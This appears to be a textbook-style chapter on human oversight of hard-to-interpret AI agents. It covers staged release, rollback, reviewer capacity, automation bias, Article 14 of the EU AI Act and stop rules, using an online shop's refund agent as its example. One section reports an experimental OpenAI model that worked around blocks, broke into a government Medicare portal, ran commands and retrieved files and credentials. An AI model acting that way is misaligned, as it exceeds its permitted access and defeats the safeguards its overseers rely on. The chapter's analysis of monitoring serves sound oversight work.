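1. **Fresh cases.** Test the repair on requests that nobody used to find the cause, write the repair or choose between versions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair* applies this rule to its own checks, which its researchers wrote after reading one group of failures and so could not test on that group. Run at least three divided by the old failure rate.
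2. **Varied wording.** Rephrase the requests, restore the cues that went with the original failure, and include requests that look similar but deserve the opposite answer, such as a late refund that a manager really did approve.
3. **Old successes.** Replay several hundred cases that used to work, or several thousand if possible. Count the regressions by severity, and compare them with two runs of the old version.
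4. **Staged release.** Send 1% of requests to the repaired agent first. If it now gives a wrong answer to one request in ten, about 100 customers a month are affected instead of 10,000. This stage won't reveal rare failures. In 1,000 requests, a failure that affects one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing, so the shop should keep watching as it raises the share.
5. **A tested way back.** Keep the old model, prompt and tools, and practise restoring them together before the release. If the shop rents its model, it should ask how long the provider will keep the old version available. A rollback can't recover money that the agent has already sent, so during the first stages a clerk should approve large refunds.

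## What human oversight requires when the system is hard to interpret

While the shop's repaired agent is on trial, a clerk approves every large refund. The clerk can prevent losses only under these conditions:

1. Timely notice: the clerk learns of a refund while there is still time to stop it. Afterwards, the clerk can only record the loss.
2. Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent: the clerk can look up the delivery date in the order database. A clerk who sees only the agent's remark about a damaged parcel will probably approve the same late refund that the agent did.
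3. Skill: the clerk knows the refund policy well enough to recognise a wrong decision that looks reasonable.
4. Time: a clerk with 30 seconds per refund can check the amount but not read the conversation.
5. Authority: the clerk can refuse a refund or switch off the agent. At Michigan's unemployment agency, internal warnings about MIDAS changed nothing because managers defended the system.
6. A working fallback: someone or something else can handle the requests if the agent stops. The shop receives about 3,300 requests a day, which at five minutes each would keep about 37 clerks busy. If it employs only two, it will be reluctant to switch off the agent even when it should.

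Overseeing any automated system requires these conditions, but the second and third are harder to meet when nobody can interpret the model. The clerk can't compare the agent's rule with the policy, so they have to judge each decision from outside evidence.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was meant to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), but it broke into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

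Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
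| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

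OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old training and evaluation runs. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese describes earlier signs, when blocks stopped the agent before it found a way around them. A program that paused any run after repeated blocks might have alerted someone in June.

After recording the incident, OpenAI took at least 29 days to report it. It then emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and the security team found it the following afternoon. Initial checks began on Monday. The agency could have moved faster, but 83 of the 88 days before the portal went offline had already passed when OpenAI sent its email.

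The notice was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. But the later statement quoted by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The government's first public account had a similar problem. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent activity on three other government websites as entirely normal. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible.

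Services Australia had its own evidence, because it could search the portal's logs for anything OpenAI had left out. Any organisation that relies on a developer's report should search its own logs before it reassures the public.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed patient records, and the portal held only aggregate statistics. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the company's handling of the response. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the company also promised tighter network restrictions, better monitoring and a task force with independent experts. If the portal had held medical records, the same delay would have left patients unaware of the access for three months.

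### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this arrangement in process plants and on flight decks, where a computer handles normal conditions and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The person then needs more skill than usual, because the plant or aircraft is already behaving abnormally. But skills fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may have lost the necessary skill after months of watching a computer.

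An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this. Similarly, a clerk who takes over in the middle of a refund conversation has to read what the agent has already promised the customer.

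Watching for rare failures is even harder. Bainbridge cites experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. If 10 of the shop's 100,000 monthly requests end in a misdirected payment, a clerk who spent five minutes on each request would see one about every 833 working hours, or five months. A program has to do this monitoring and alert the clerk. Making the clerk keep a log wouldn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

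An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. Anthropic's evaluations missed its infrastructure bugs partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. If the refund agent keeps retrying failed payments until they succeed, the scaffold should report the retries even though every customer gets paid.

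She suggests keeping operators in practice by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by giving them time on a simulator. The shop could send 2% of ordinary requests to its clerks, which would take about 167 hours a month. It could also have them practise on recorded fraud attempts. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends training people in general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice from real failures.

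Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring can be an "impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. The objection is strong for a model that predicts which customers will commit fraud. It is much weaker for a refund deadline, because the shop uses the agent to save labour and a clerk can check the date in the order record.

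### Whether people catch a system's mistakes

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe.

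Studies show that people overseeing algorithms sometimes trust them too much and sometimes override them too often. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

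Explaining an algorithm's predictions to people has not solved the problem of oversight. In some experiments, explanations did not improve how people used the predictions. In others, they made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Another study found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. A language model's written reasoning could also lead a reviewer to trust a wrong answer.

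Other results are more encouraging. Staff who screened child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. People can also do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but doesn't eliminate it.

All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and much of it concerns risk scores, so the shop can't use it to determine how often a clerk will catch a language model's mistakes. To find out, the shop could add 120 known bad decisions to the replies its clerks review in a month. If they caught 108, their true catch rate would probably be between 83% and 94%. The shop could also show the agent's reasoning with half of these cases and only the order record with the other half. With 60 cases in each group, it would have about an 80% chance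 of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 70%.

Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. That risk is small here because about a third of the flagged replies are already real failures, and adding 120 to the usual 3,000 would hardly change what the clerks see.

### Who takes the blame, and why a person may still be needed

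Oversight can also shift blame to people with little control over the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to put it into use.

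He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and agencies could not use the algorithm without approval. He thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only because people will frequently override it.

The strongest reply is that some decisions need human judgement even if people make more mistakes on average. Green himself cites the philosophical argument that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. Suppose a customer misses the 30-day deadline because she is in hospital. The agent correctly applies the policy and refuses her request. A clerk can decide that the policy was never meant for such a case, make an exception, explain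 it and take responsibility for it. A study that scored decisions against the written policy would count that exception as an error.

Green answers that people struggle to balance an algorithm's advice against other considerations because they give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. That is a good reason to let the clerk read the customer's case and make a preliminary decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. The reply supports giving people real power over exceptions, but it gives much less support to a system in which a clerk approves hundreds of refunds a day and almost never refuses one.

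### How much reviewers can read

The refund agent's grader flags 3,000 replies a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 250 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. With the error rates used earlier, about 1,026 of the flagged replies are real failures, and another 256 failures go unflagged. If the reviewers catch 90% of the failures they see, the results are:

| | Failures |
|---|---|
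| Caught by reviewers | 923 |
| Flagged, but missed by reviewers | 103 |
| Never flagged | 256 |
| Total | 1,282 |

About 360 failures still get through. Perfect reviewers would reduce that number only to 256, because the rest are among the 97,000 replies that were never flagged. Reviewers find a real failure in about one in three flagged replies, or roughly one every 15 minutes. Only one in 379 unflagged replies is a failure, so finding each one by hand would take more than 30 hours. The shop would do better to improve the grader than to search the unflagged replies.

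The 90% catch rate may also fall as the workload grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

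The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical pull request also became longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
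| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have had little spare capacity for detailed work, although an approval without comment may still follow careful reading.

The study found some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that nobody reversed, incidents, and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, and because automated review increased, it cannot show what would have happened if human review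 had decreased without more automated review.

If doubling the workload at the shop similarly lowered the clerks' catch rate from 90% to 60%, the number of failures that got through each month would rise from about 360 to 670. A report that counted only completed reviews would not show this increase.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

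The shop's refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but a learned system doing the same job as MIDAS probably would, because the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do the following:

| Ability | Difficulty when nobody can interpret the model |
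|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice unexpected behaviour | High: two models can pass the same tests and fail in different situations |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Moderate: people can learn about the bias and still defer to the system |
| Interpret the output correctly | High: the model's explanation may leave out the real cause |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Low to permit, high to do well |
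| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Low: a stop button works without any explanation, provided there is a fallback |

The developer must build some of these abilities into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

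These requirements are more specific than the calls for "meaningful" oversight that Green criticised, and explicitly cover skill and authority. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and install a stop button without testing whether they notice a wrong decision. Planted cases, like those the shop could use to test its clerks, would help measure how often they do.

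Compliance may still be possible when a model is uninterpretable, because an overseer can learn the system's limits from tests without understanding its weights. For example, the developer could report that the system makes more mistakes on handwritten forms than on typed ones. But the overseer would learn only about the conditions that someone thought to test.

### Reviewing everything, reviewing samples and stopping automatically

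The shop has three main ways to organise oversight:

| Method | Work per month | What it misses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every action | 8,300 hours | Mistakes that the clerk doesn't notice | A small number of severe, irreversible actions |
| A clerk reviews 300 random cases afterwards | 25 hours | Most individual failures | Common mistakes that the shop can correct later |
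| A program stops the agent when it crosses a limit | Very little until it stops | Failures that the program can't recognise | Fast or repeated failures with a clear signal |

Approving every request would take more than 50 full-time clerks, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. But if only 1,000 refunds a month exceed £500, a clerk can approve them in about 83 hours. This protects against large losses as long as a thief can't split a large refund into several small ones.

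Reviewing a random sample prevents very few failures, but it shows the shop what is going wrong. A sample of 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of requests. Random samples also include replies that the grader passed, so they can reveal kinds of failure it misses. They are almost useless for detecting misdirected payments, which usually happen 10 times a month, because a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including even one.

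A stop rule can react much faster. Suppose the program that checks the account on each refund normally blocks 10 payments a month, and the shop suspends all of the agent's payments if the program blocks three in one day. If the blocked payments are independent, chance alone would trigger this rule about once every seven months. If the rate suddenly rose to 100 a month, the rule would have a 65% chance of stopping the agent on the first day and an 88% chance within two days.

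A limit of two blocked payments a day would react sooner but cause a false alarm more than once a month, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms. Neither limit is good at detecting gradual change. If blocked payments doubled to 20 a month, the limit of three a day would take about a month on average to stop the agent, so the shop should also compare monthly totals.

The shop has to decide in advance who can restart the agent and what they must check first. Otherwise, someone under pressure from a growing queue may restart it before anyone knows why it stopped. While it is off, the shop could send the most urgent requests to its clerks and tell other customers to expect a delay.

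How fast a failure develops matters as much as its severity. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, as it would be for the refund agent or for a training run like the one that reached the Medicare portal. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a failure can develop within seconds, a person can't work out what is happening in time, and the system needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concludes that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.
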